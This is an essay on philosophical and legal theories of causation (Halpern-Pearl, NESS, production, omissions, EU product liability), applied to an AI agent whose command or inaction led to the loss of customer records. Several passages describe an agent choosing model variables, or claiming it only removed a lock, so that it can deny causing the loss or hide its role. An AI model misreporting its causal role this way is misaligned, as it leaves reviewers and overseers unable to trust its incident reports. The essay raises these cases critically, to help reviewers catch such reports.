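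The definitions sometimes disagree about whether an action is a cause. Halpern describes two companies that pollute a river, one with 100 kilograms and the other with 60, and kill the fish. If 80 kilograms would have been enough to kill them, then under the modified definition only the first company is a cause, and the second is not even part of one. Under the 2005 version, the second company is a cause if the first could have dumped somewhere between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if its only options were 0 and 100. It is odd for the second company's status to depend on what the first might have done, though Halpern notes that the second company would typically be considered a contributor in law. An agent that wrote 60 gigabytes to a disk with 80 free, while another job wrote 100, is in the second company's position. It should report the amounts and the limit, since the label "cause" or "not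 a cause" alone would omit information the reader needs.

The choice of variables is a bigger risk when the agent is judging itself. Let X be 1 if the agent's command deletes the records without the script's help, so that X = A ∧ ¬S, and rewrite the transaction's equation as L = S ∨ X. This gives the right value of L for every combination of A and S. But the script is now a cause by itself, because the records survive if X is held at its actual value of 0 and S is set to 0. The agent's command is no longer even part of a cause. Halpern gives the same construction for the forest fire and considers the result an advantage, because the extra variable shows what the modeller cares about. But an agent could use such a variable to remove its command from the causes without writing a false equation, either to hide its role or just because it habitually describes events from the script's side. A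 reviewer can catch this only by seeing the model and asking why it has a variable for the agent acting alone and none for the script acting alone.

### Counterexamples to the modified definition

The modified definition also gives awkward results in some cases. In one example, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they go. Under the modified definition, only the first person's vote is a cause, because if the second person had voted to stay, the first would have faced four opponents and won anyway. Halpern feels that both votes were causes, and gets that result by adding variables that record which rule decided the outcome.

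In Hitchcock's variant of the bodyguard story, the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the man dies. So the antidote counts as a cause of his survival under every version of the test, even though it only undid a danger that it had created. By the same reasoning, an agent whose job starts a faulty script and also locks the records against it could claim to have saved the records.

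Halpern's reply uses the normality ranking. The test relies on an alternative in which the assassin poisons coffee that has no antidote in it. This contradicts the story, so the alternative is too abnormal to count. He responds similarly to the train example. If the model has variables for which track the train took, we can hold "went left" at 0, set the lever to the left, and conclude that the train never arrives. But a train that fails to go where the lever sends it is less normal than what happened.

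Applied strictly, this reply would also imply that the agent was not a cause in the preemption variant, because the test there relies on a script that finds the records and does not delete them. The agent still counts as a cause only if its own deletion was at least as strange as the script's failure to delete. That may be true if the agent should not have been deleting customer records. But if the deletion was routine, the reply solves the antidote problem and risks losing one of the definition's best results, that the agent is a cause in the preemption variant.

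A test can also hold too much fixed. Hitchcock's 2001 definition examines one causal path at a time and holds everything off that path fixed. Suppose an agent gives one instruction to two worker programs, and each deletes the records. If the second worker's deletion is held fixed, the records are lost whether or not the first worker receives the instruction, and the same is true with the workers swapped. The instruction therefore does not count as a cause under this definition, although it passes the but-for test. The modified definition correctly counts it as a cause because it allows W to be empty, so nothing has to be held fixed.

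Halpern knows of no way to prove that any definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that one is useful. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) criticises the practice of rejecting a definition for one wrong verdict on a favourite example. The work it criticises relied heavily on two cases, one of early preemption and one of a switch like the train lever, where C should be a cause only in the first. One of the definitions proposed in that work makes C a cause in both, which apparently nobody had noticed.

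### Causation as production

All these definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise. But when people explain why Suzy is the one who broke the bottle, they tend to say that her rock hit it. Hall concludes that the word "cause" covers two relations: dependence, which is the but-for relation, and production, in which one event helps to bring about another through a connected process.

In Hall's view, production has three features. Whatever produces a producer of an event E also produces E. An unbroken series of events in space and time connects a cause to what it produces. And whether a process produces E depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. Dependence need not have any of these features, but it can hold between omissions and events, whereas on Hall's account a failure to act produces nothing. He thinks the clearest case of one relation holding without the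 other is double prevention, where one event prevents something that would have prevented another event.

The last of the three features gives an agent a practical way to handle late preemption. Lewis had already suggested something like it to rescue his own theory. The agent can compare the actual night with an imagined one on which it sent the same command to the same database but no script was due. On the imagined night, the loss clearly depends on the command. If the process from command to loss was the same on both nights, then the command caused the loss on both, even though a script was due on the actual night.

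Hall warns that "the same process" has to mean more than the same two events. A lit fuse followed by an explosion is a causal process only if the fuse was connected to the bomb that exploded. So he compares the effect and all its causes back to some earlier time. For the agent, the comparison would include the permission it used, its connection to the production database and the rows its command touched. It also has to tolerate small differences, such as those caused by the slight gravitational pull of Billy's rock on Suzy's. Hall leaves open how much difference is too much.

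Production also deals well with harms that an action only postponed. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire would not have happened without the rain, so the rain passes the but-for test. Hall argues that the fire depends on the rain, but the rain did not produce it. Likewise, if an agent rescues records from one faulty script and a second script deletes them a month later, the agent can say that its rescue did not produce the deletion, even though the deletion depended on it.

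A report on a harm like the one at PocketOS should probably list the two relations separately. The agent's request produced the deletion. The loss probably depended on the interface's lack of a confirmation step, although that absence produced nothing. Readers need the first fact to understand what destroyed the data, but the second matters at least as much for preventing another loss.

Hall is more confident that there are two relations than in his own account of production, which he calls speculative and limits to deterministic worlds. In software, it can also be unclear what counts as an unbroken process. When two deletions take effect in one transaction, which one reached the rows may depend only on how the database happens to carry them out.

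### Doubts about a single theory

Hall and the philosopher L. A. Paul surveyed the field and concluded in 2013 that the prospects for a "relatively simple, elegant and intuitively attractive, unified theory of causation" were dim. More recent writers mostly agree. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that none of the main approaches fully reduces causation to something else, though some help to distinguish useful concepts, such as direct cause, contributing cause and actual cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls a universal mathematical definition of actual causation elusive and notes that some authors, including Fischer, argue for several definitions.

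Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, are more hopeful. Neuron diagrams are drawings in which circles stand for events and lines show which events trigger or block others. Vervoort and Nikolaev propose a definition that gives the intuitive answer for all 25 diagrams in their test, many of them from Paul and Hall's book, which discusses about 50. They admit it does not cover every case in the literature. The close fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because they chose some of the diagrams to help find and check the definition, and relied on their own judgment where the book gave no verdict.

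An agent can do useful work without a unified theory of causation. If it has enough compute, it can apply more than one test to the same model and report where the results differ.

### The cost of deciding

An agent may have to try every possible set W to test one command under the modified definition. The preemption variant has three variables besides the command and the loss, so there are 2³ = 8 sets to try. With 30 such variables, there would be more than a billion sets.

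Halpern shows that deciding whether a single event is a cause under this definition is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. No known method solves all cases of them in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the candidate cause can consist of several events, the agent must also show that no smaller set of them would do. This raises the complexity to D₁ᴾ, a class of problems that combine one NP question with one question whose "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly.

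The 2005 version is harder. Each of the three variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which makes 27 possibilities. Each possibility that reveals a dependence must also pass the second test for every selection of variables. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues prove that the problem for single events is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class of problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. For causes of any size, it is complete for the corresponding class D₂ᴾ. As with NP, these results concern the worst case, and small models are easy under either definition.

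If an agent reports that its command was a cause under the modified definition, it can name the variables it held fixed, and a reviewer can check the claim with a single pass through the equations. If the agent denies having caused the loss, which is the answer that favors it, no comparably short proof is known in general, and the reviewer may have to repeat the whole search.

*Why so? or Why no?* (2009) shows that, for a related definition, the problem takes only polynomial time when the variables form a tree and each has a limited number of direct influences. But the preemption variant is not a tree, because AD affects L both directly and by stopping the script.

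Sampling can also save effort. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, by Rafal Urbaniak and colleagues, estimates the weighted share of sets W that reveal a dependence, instead of searching for one that does. The method draws sets at random, changes the candidate cause, runs the model and averages the results. It combines this with a check on whether the outcome persists when the candidate keeps its actual value. The result is a score instead of a yes or no, and the method works with models that include chance.

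In the preemption variant, holding fixed either SD alone or both SD and S reveals that the loss depends on the agent's command. These are two of the eight sets, so if every set were equally likely, each draw would have a one in four chance of finding the dependence, and 20 draws would all miss it about 0.3 per cent of the time. No set reveals a dependence on the script.

Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate the method with a bank that checks the credit scores of men only and rejects everybody else. Alice has a bad score, and the bank rejects her application. Changing her gender alone would not have helped, because the bank would then have checked her score and rejected her for that. Changing her score alone would not have helped either, because the bank never looked at it. If we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, her rejection depends on her gender, and the method ranks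 gender above credit. If we hold nothing fixed, it wrongly ranks credit above gender.

The scores agreed with the exact definition in all ten checks on a synthetic model that included preemption and overdetermination. Under certain conditions, a score is provably above zero exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. Within 60 minutes on inexpensive hardware, sampling could handle larger models than exact enumeration could. But random draws can miss a dependence that appears in only a few sets, and in the worst case sampling takes as much computation as trying every set. The analyst also has to choose the weights, which affect the score, and supply a complete causal model, which is likely to be the hardest requirement to meet for an agent working from an incident log.

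## The tests courts use

Judges had to rule on cases of preemption and overdetermination long before anyone wrote equations for them. Common-law courts first decide factual cause, which is whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm at all. If it did, they decide legal or "proximate" cause, which is whether the defendant should be held legally responsible for it.

### Factual cause and legal cause

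*Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) illustrates the difference between actual and proximate cause with someone who recklessly throws a stone. The stone stuns a bird, which falls into a smokestack, catches fire, revives, flies off and dies over a fireworks factory. The fireworks explode, and ten blocks away the vibrations knock a flowerpot onto a passer-by's head. The throw was an actual cause of the head injury. But nobody could have foreseen the injury, so under a foreseeability test of proximate cause the thrower is not liable for it.

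An agent with a good log can often work out factual cause. Proximate cause also depends on policy about how far liability should reach, which the log doesn't contain.

The names of the two concepts also cause confusion. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) cites a study of American jury instructions in which almost a quarter of the people interviewed took "proximate cause" to mean an approximate cause, an estimated cause or some kind of fabrication. A quarter thought a "legal cause" was the opposite of an illegal one. If someone asks an agent for "the proximate cause" of an outage, the agent should probably check what they want to know.

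The Second Restatement of Torts, a 1965 summary of American injury law by the American Law Institute, applies the but-for test by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had not been negligent. In the running incident, suppose the company's rules let the agent delete customer records only after copying them, and the agent skipped the copy. If the agent had done nothing, the faulty script would have destroyed the records anyway. But if it had copied the records first, the company could have restored them, so its failure to copy them passes the but-for test even in the preemption variant. In a causal model, the modeller chooses which alternative to compare against. The law requires that alternative to be careful conduct, but somebody still has to decide what careful conduct would have been.

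### The merged fires

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (Minnesota, 1920) and *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (Wisconsin, 1927), a railway's fire joined another fire and the two burned the plaintiff's property. Even without the railway's fire, the other fire would or might have destroyed it. Under the but-for test neither fire was a cause, but both courts held the railway liable. The transaction variant of the running incident, in which the agent's command and the script take effect together, has the same structure.

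The *Anderson* court required only that the railway's fire be "a material or substantial factor" in the damage, and the American Law Institute built its definition of legal cause around the phrase "substantial factor". Wright complains that the phrase gives no useful guidance and mixes factual cause with the question of how far responsibility should extend. The Institute's first Restatement in 1934 listed several considerations for deciding whether a factor was substantial, including how much time had passed and how extraordinary the result looked in hindsight. The Institute dropped the hindsight consideration in 1948, reasoning that a surprising result can be just as much an effect as an expected one.

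The first and second Restatements also contained a more definite rule for merged fires. If two forces are "actively operating" and each is sufficient by itself, the defendant's force may count as a substantial factor. Wright shows that this wording fails in similar cases. Suppose the other fire had burned the house down before the railway's fire arrived. The late fire was not actually sufficient to destroy the house, so the requirement that *each* force be sufficient is not met, and under the rule neither fire destroyed the house.

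In another of his examples, a chain can hold 200 pounds until Bob lets a link rust, which lowers its limit to 150. Carol hangs 220 pounds on it and it breaks. Her load would have broken the chain even without the rust, and the rusty chain would have broken under a permitted load of 200 pounds. But rust is not an actively operating force, so the rule counts neither the rust nor Carol's load as a cause. Software has many conditions like the rust, such as an access permission that nobody has narrowed.

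The rule can also fail when many small contributions combine to cause a harm. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (New York, 1904), 26 mill owners each released a little sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's land downstream useless. No single owner's discharge was necessary or sufficient to cause this, but the court held that the discharges together had caused the injury.

The Third Restatement, whose volume on physical harm came out in 2010, drops "substantial factor". It keeps the but-for test and adds a rule for multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts would, without the others, have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. The commentary extends this rule to acts that are sufficient only in combination. For example, if three people lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain and it goes over, when any two of them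 would have been enough to push it, all three are causes.

### Two supreme courts

The wording of a statute or contract can matter more than any general rule. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court interpreted a law that sets a minimum sentence of 20 years for a drug dealer if death "results from" the use of the drug. Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after taking it with several other drugs. Medical experts said the heroin had contributed to the death, but not that Banka would have lived without it. The Court held that "results from" requires but-for causation, so the longer sentence could not stand. It relied partly on the ordinary meaning of phrases such as "because of", which researchers have since tested on ordinary readers. The Court left open what would happen if the heroin had been enough to kill Banka by itself, so the decision doesn't conflict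 with the merged-fires cases.

The UK Supreme Court did not require but-for causation in *FCA v Arch* (2021), a test case about business insurance during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some policies covered losses resulting from cases of a disease within 25 miles of the insured premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the national restrictions even without the cases near any particular business. By that reasoning, no area's cases caused the restrictions. The judges held that each Covid-19 case was an equally effective cause. They imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. Nobody's push is necessary or sufficient, but it seems right to call each one a cause.

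Both courts were interpreting a text, and the purposes of the two texts partly explain the results. Adding years to a prison sentence is a serious matter when the defendant's contribution may have made no difference, whereas the insurers had sold cover against diseases that can spread widely. An agent therefore can't say whether its action "legally caused" a loss without knowing which law or contract applies.

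### The NESS test

Wright's own proposal is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré published the basic idea in 1959, and Wright developed it from 1985 onwards. It starts from Hume's view that a claim about a particular cause relies on a general law, under which a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold together. John Stuart Mill added that several sets of conditions may each be sufficient for the same result, even on a single occasion.

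The condition has to be necessary for the set to be sufficient, but it need not be necessary for the result. If it didn't have to be necessary for either, almost anything could be a cause. Wright gives the example of a pink ribbon in the hair of the person who started a fire. A set of conditions that is sufficient for the fire is still sufficient with the ribbon added.

In the transaction variant, one sufficient set contains the agent's command, its permission to delete and the existence of the records, but not the script. Without the command, that set is no longer sufficient, so the command is a cause. The script is also a cause, because a second set is sufficient only with the script in it. Wright calls such causes duplicative.

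In the preemption variant, the script's set of conditions includes the records still existing at 02:05. They were already gone, so the set was never complete and the script is not a cause. The command's set was complete at 02:00, so the command is a cause even though the script was ready to run.

Hart and Honoré did not apply the test to people's reasons for acting, or to merely giving someone else an opportunity to act. Wright dropped both restrictions. Under his version, whoever left the PocketOS token where the agent could find it contributed to the deletion, and whether that person should be held responsible is a separate question.

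He also extended the test to small contributions. If 15 of the 26 mill owners' discharges were enough to ruin the land, any one discharge forms a sufficient set with 14 others. Those 14 would not have been enough alone, so every discharge is a cause. For unequal contributions, Wright describes the larger one as "at least" a certain size. In the river example, the two companies dumped 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant, and 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. One sufficient set consists of the second company's 60 kilograms and the fact that the first dumped at least 20. This set is not sufficient without the 60, so the second company is a cause, whereas under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition it was not even part of one.

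| Event | But-for test | Modified Halpern–Pearl | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's command, script then finds nothing | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Script that finds nothing | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Agent's command, one transaction with the script | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Larger polluter (100 kg) | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Smaller polluter (60 kg) | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |

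The legal and philosophical tests agree about preemption but differ over causes that operate together. They differ partly because a court has to decide separately whether each defendant is liable, and calling a defendant's act "part of a cause" would leave that unclear.

Courts have nevertheless been slow to adopt the NESS test by name. In *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, West recommends it to Scottish judges but sees no sign that American courts use it. Wright himself agrees that nobody can expect jurors or judges to work through its more technical steps. A program could do so more easily, if someone can define "sufficient" exactly.

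### The trouble with "sufficient"

Halpern objects that the NESS test doesn't clearly define sufficiency, and he illustrates the problem with one of Wright's own examples. Paula poisons a cup of tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. The poison does not kill Victoria, yet the poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death, since she will either die of the poison or already be dead.

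Wright answers that the set must also include the condition that Victoria was alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that the set seems to guarantee her death without that condition. If we add it, perhaps we should also add that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote, and it is unclear where to stop.

The script in the preemption variant raises the same difficulty. Whenever S = 1, the records are gone by morning, because the script deletes them if the agent hasn't already. If "sufficient" means only that the outcome is guaranteed, the script caused the loss.

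Fumerton and Kress pose a dilemma about the meaning of "sufficient". If it means that the conditions and the laws of nature together guarantee the outcome, the test gives wrong answers in some cases of preemption. If it means *causally* sufficient, the test relies on the concept of causation it is meant to explain. They also doubt that the test can handle chance, since a cause that only makes an outcome likely may not belong to any sufficient set.

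The circularity, which causal models share, is a serious defect for a philosopher trying to explain what causation is. It matters much less to an agent that knows how scripts and databases generally behave and is trying to find out what caused a particular loss.

Under Halpern's repair, the causal NESS test, a set of actual events is strongly sufficient for an outcome if fixing those events guarantees the outcome under all the background conditions that the model allows. Fixing them must still guarantee the outcome when we also fix any other facts about what actually happened. A single event is a cause if it belongs to a strongly sufficient set that would not be strongly sufficient without it.

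The script fails this test. S = 1 guarantees the loss, but not if we also hold fixed that the script deleted nothing (SD = 0), because the records then survive if the agent sends no command. The agent's command passes because A = 1 guarantees the loss whatever else from that night we hold fixed.

Halpern admits that considering all background conditions may be too strict. If bad weather would have cancelled an election, no set of votes guarantees a win, so under that test nobody's vote caused the victory, even if the weather was fine. He suggests considering only a limited set of background conditions, but someone then has to choose that set.

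*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) found a more serious fault in Halpern's version. In one example, a supervisor will shoot the victim if her trainee loses his nerve. He does, and she shoots. Her shot passes the but-for test but is not a cause under Halpern's version. The victim dies under every background condition in the model, so no event is needed to guarantee the death. Engineers often build backups that work like the supervisor. An agent using Halpern's version could conclude that nothing caused a harm that a backup had plainly produced.

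Beckers applies the NESS test to one equation at a time and joins the results into a chain. A = 1 is enough for AD = 1, and AD = 1 is enough for L = 1, so the command caused the loss. The script could affect the loss only by deleting records. It deleted none, so no chain connects it to the loss.

However, chains can also make restraint a cause. Suppose on another night the agent sends no command, and the script finds the records and deletes them. The script could do this only because the agent had not deleted them first. A chain therefore runs from A = 0 through AD = 0 and SD = 1 to the loss, so the agent counts as having caused the loss by leaving the records alone. Beckers considers the same result unacceptable in the story of Suzy and Billy.

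His Counterfactual NESS definition also requires an alternative to the candidate cause that would not have produced the outcome along the same path or any part of it. On that other night, sending the command would have caused the loss through AD, which is part of the path through AD and SD, so the agent's restraint is not a cause. On the original night, the command caused the loss through AD alone. Withholding it would have led to the loss only by the longer path, so the command is still a cause.

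This definition works well for the running incident, but like Lewis's chains, it makes pulling the train lever a cause of the arrival, because each track is a separate path.

### Testing the definitions on legal cases

*A Causal Model Checker for Legal Cases* (Liepiņa, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that takes a causal model and reports whether an event was a cause under each of six definitions. The researchers tried it on six scenarios, most of them from real cases. No definition gave the answers they considered right in all six. Every query took less than ten seconds on a laptop, although the models were small.

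In 1973 Bush shot Geller in Brooklyn, and Dlugash then fired several more shots into the body. This scenario has essentially the same equations as the preemption variant. Plain NESS wrongly counts Dlugash's shots as a cause of death, for the same reason that it can count the script as a cause. A stepwise version of NESS, similar to Beckers's chains, counts only Bush's shots, as does the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

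The stepwise version gave the wrong answer only in a scenario where a soldier shoots a prisoner whom his sergeant would otherwise have shot. It did not count the soldier's shot as a cause. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gave the wrong answer only in a scenario based on *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, a 2002 British asbestos case. It counted pairs of exposures as causes, but not any single exposure.

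The *Fairchild* result deserves less weight than the others. In the model, exposure at any two of three employers was enough to give Mr Fairchild lung cancer. According to West, however, the disease was mesothelioma, and the judges could not tell which exposure had started it. The program can show what follows from a model, but a lawyer or an agent still has to get the facts right.

### When nobody can prove the cause

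Better definitions of causation don't help when evidence is missing, so courts have developed rules for deciding without it. In *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third man and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. Under the normal rule, the injured man would have lost against both hunters, since neither was more likely than not to have hit him. The court instead shifted the burden of proof, making each hunter liable unless he could show that he had not caused the injury.

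British judges have sometimes accepted proof that a defendant's conduct increased the risk of harm, without proof that it caused the harm. In *McGhee v National Coal Board*, a man developed dermatitis after working in hot, dusty conditions and cycling home unwashed because his employer provided no washing facilities. He could not prove that washing would have prevented the disease. The House of Lords held that the employer had materially increased the risk, and treated this as a material contribution to the disease. *Fairchild* extended the idea to employers who might not have caused the harm. Lord Bingham thought it unjust that a victim could recover damages if one employer had been careless but get nothing if two had.

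West objects that such exceptions abandon the causal requirement for reasons of fairness, when the requirement is meant to set a clear limit on liability. But the exceptions have limits. In *Kay's Tutor v Ayrshire and Arran Health Board* (1987), a hospital gave a boy an overdose of penicillin and he became deaf. His claim failed because there was no evidence that such an overdose can cause deafness, so the court had no basis for inferring that this one had.

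Criminal courts resolve doubt in the defendant's favour. In the Dlugash case, the medical witnesses could not say whether Geller was still alive when Dlugash shot him. New York's highest court held that the prosecution had failed to prove he was, so Dlugash could be guilty only of attempted murder. The model of the case leaves out this doubt and has Geller already dead when Dlugash fires.

These rules determine who bears the loss when the cause is uncertain, and an agent should not treat them as evidence of what caused the harm. Suppose two agents each send an unauthorised delete command, only one command reaches the records, and the logs are lost. A court that followed *Summers* might hold both operators liable. Each agent should still report about an even chance that its command deleted the records.

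### The EU's presumptions of causation

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) brings rules of this kind to software, which it counts as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several presumptions make this easier:

- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
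- If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court presumes the defect.
- If technical complexity or something similar makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The first uses a general tendency to settle a particular case, which is risky when preemption is possible. Suppose the faulty script ran first, so the agent's command had nothing to delete. The loss would still be typical of an agent that deletes too freely, and its manufacturer would need evidence such as the row counts to show that the script was responsible. Detailed agent logs could therefore help either side.

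If the agent and another firm's script both caused the damage, the directive does not let the manufacturer pay less because of the script's role. The manufacturer also cannot escape liability because the defect arrived in a later software update, if it controlled the update.

However, the directive would not help the company in the running incident, because only natural persons can claim, and it covers the loss of data only if the data are not used for professional purposes. An individual whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim.

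The new rules cover only products that reach the EU market, or first come into use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve states had drafts and the other twelve had published none. The Finnish and Swedish drafts seemed to make the presumption for difficult cases easier to obtain, which may conflict with the directive's ban on national variations. As of 4 December, the Austrian government had still not submitted a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

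In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have added a presumption of causation for claims that depend on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the existing AI Act was enough. For now, a business that loses data to an agent has to rely on its contracts and national law, and will usually have to prove the causal link itself.

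## When the agent failed to act

In the version of the running incident where the agent fails to act, it sees an alert about the faulty script but raises no alarm, and the script deletes the customer records. An alarm would have saved the records, so the agent's silence is a but-for cause of their loss.

Everyone else's failure to stop the script also passes the test. Any engineer or intern could have logged in at 02:04 and stopped it. Philosophers call this the selection problem. It arose earlier with the gardener and the Queen, whose failures to water the flowers both passed the test. Beebee (2004) adds that the absence of events other than human actions can pass too. A neighbour's orchids would also have survived if the roof had leaked above them, or if a cow had wandered in and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail.

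The agent's log lists the commands that ran that night, but not what failed to happen. The agent needs some reason to include its own failure to act in the causal model but not the intern's.

### Four answers to the selection problem

Beebee answers that no absence causes anything, because she takes causation to be a relation between events and a failure to water is not an event. She still accepts that the orchids died *because* Flora, the neighbour who usually watered them, failed to do so. An explanation can give information about an event's causal history without naming a cause, and from this one we learn that Flora did not water the orchids and that they would have lived if she had. It is equally true that they died because you failed to water them, but saying so would mislead anyone who wanted to know whom to blame.

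On Beebee's view, the script caused the loss and the agent's silence only helps to explain it. An agent that applied this view strictly could deny having caused the loss, but most people would misunderstand the denial. It would do better to say that the company lost the records because the script ran and because the agent saw the alert but raised no alarm.

Beebee must say that ordinary speakers are wrong to count Flora's omission as a cause. She replies that her opponents must correct ordinary speakers too, because anyone who counts Flora's omission has no principled way to exclude a stranger's. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* rejects several arguments for views like hers, including appeals to physics and to a simpler account of what exists.

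Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, also denies that omissions are causes. He holds that causation requires a physical process that carries something like energy or momentum from cause to effect, as a thrown rock does when it breaks a window. An omission can only "quasi-cause" an outcome, which happens when something else caused the outcome and the omitted act would have prevented it by interfering with that cause. The agent's silence fits this definition, since the script deleted the records and an alarm would have led an engineer to interrupt the script. Dowe thinks the distinction between causes and quasi-causes matters only in metaphysics, and that in practice quasi-causes explain outcomes and provide evidence for them much as causes do.

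His definition covers the intern too. Dowe compares failing to report what you know about a planned terrorist attack with failing to be in the pub where you would have overheard the plot. Both omissions quasi-cause the attack, but we are inclined to call only the first a cause, and he allows that knowledge and negligence may explain why. An agent that read the alert is like the person who knew about the attack, while one that had no reason to open the log is like the person who wasn't in the pub. Botterill and Lavelle (2013), in *The Absent Relata Problem*, find both Beebee's and Dowe's accounts unsatisfactory and prefer to start from contrastive explanations of why one thing happened rather than another.

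Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, by contrast, accepts that absences can be causes and that there is "far more of it than we would normally want to mention". For example, the absence of nerve gas from the air is keeping us alive. We rarely say so because a true statement can be irrelevant, misleading or already known to everyone. By this reasoning, the intern's silence also caused the loss, and the context determines whose silence is worth mentioning. This is a plausible account of conversation, but it doesn't help an agent much when nobody has said why they are asking. It also allows an evasive but true report, such as "many people's failure to act caused this loss".

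The philosopher Sarah McGrath instead makes the selection part of causation itself. According to her 2005 proposal, as summarised in Vaassen's *Absence and Abnormality* (2022), an absence causes an outcome if the outcome depends on it and the missing event would have been a *normal* way to prevent that outcome. McGrath interprets "normal" about as broadly as Halpern and Hitchcock do. An alarm clock is supposed to ring, so one that fails to ring can make someone late. If the agent's job includes watching for alerts, raising an alarm is a normal way for it to stop a faulty script, so its failure to raise one is a cause. A chance login by an intern is not a normal way to stop the script. This is the closest of the four accounts to ordinary speech, and experiments confirm that norms affect which omissions people call causes.

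Beebee considers a similar proposal and objects that it makes causal facts depend on human standards. Suppose Flora does favours for her neighbours but always stops after a month. If she waters a neighbour's plants for 30 days and then stops, her failure to water them on day 31 is abnormal compared with the previous 30 days but normal compared with her habits over the years, and nothing determines which comparison to use.

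She also tries to avoid norms by counting an omission as a cause only if the missing act could easily have happened. This might appeal to an agent's designer, who could check the logs to see how often the agent responds to alerts. But the test excuses habitual neglect, because if the agent had ignored 99 of the last 100 alerts, an alarm that night could not easily have happened, and its silence would not count as a cause. Beebee makes the same point about a man who never looks after his dog. We still think his neglect caused the dog to go blind.

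### Removing a safeguard

Suppose now that the records have a lock that prevents anyone from deleting them. At 02:00 the agent removes the lock to speed up its maintenance job, and at 02:05 the script deletes the records. Let G be 1 if the agent removes the lock and K be 1 if the lock is in place at 02:05:

K = ¬G

SD = S ∧ ¬K

L = SD

This is double prevention, because the agent prevented something that would have prevented the loss. In one of Hall's examples, a bomber has a single escort, whose pilot shoots down an enemy fighter that would have shot down the bomber. The bomber then destroys its target. The destruction depends on the escort pilot's shot, but nothing travels from that shot to the target.

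Removing the lock led to the loss only through an absence, because all it did was leave the records unprotected. In other respects it looks like any other action, since it has an entry in the log and the loss would not have happened without it. In Hall's terms, the loss depended on the removal but was not produced by it. Dowe would call this quasi-causation, the term he applies to a case where a woman hides a man's medicine and the man dies.

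An agent might therefore report that it only removed a lock and that the script caused the loss. That excuse would also apply to clear cases of causing harm. Dowe points out that even holding someone's head under water kills by preventing her from getting oxygen. Vaassen gives the similar example of a single-action revolver. After the user cocks the hammer, a small catch called the sear holds it back against a spring, and pulling the trigger only moves the sear out of the way. If causes could not work through absences, pulling the trigger would not cause the gun to fire.

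Software often works like this. On many file systems, deleting a file removes only the entry that points to it, and the contents remain on the disk until something overwrites them. Whether a deletion destroys data directly or only stops protecting it from being overwritten can depend on details the agent never sees.

Vaassen also uses revolvers to argue against the normality accounts. Once someone pulls the trigger, the sear is supposed to release the hammer. It is therefore normal for the sear not to block the hammer, yet this absence of blocking seems to be a cause of the shot. That counts against the simple rule that only abnormal absences are causes. It doesn't count against McGrath's proposal, because the sear holding the hammer while the trigger is unpulled is a normal way for a cocked gun not to fire. But in a double-action revolver, one trigger pull both cocks and releases the hammer.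 The sear could prevent that shot only by malfunctioning, so it isn't a normal preventer, and McGrath's proposal wrongly implies that the sear's release of the hammer did not cause the shot. Vaassen leaves open whether a refined version could avoid this problem.

The safest course for an agent is to treat removing a safeguard as an action and to apply the tests to that action. Even an authorised, routine removal passes the but-for test here.

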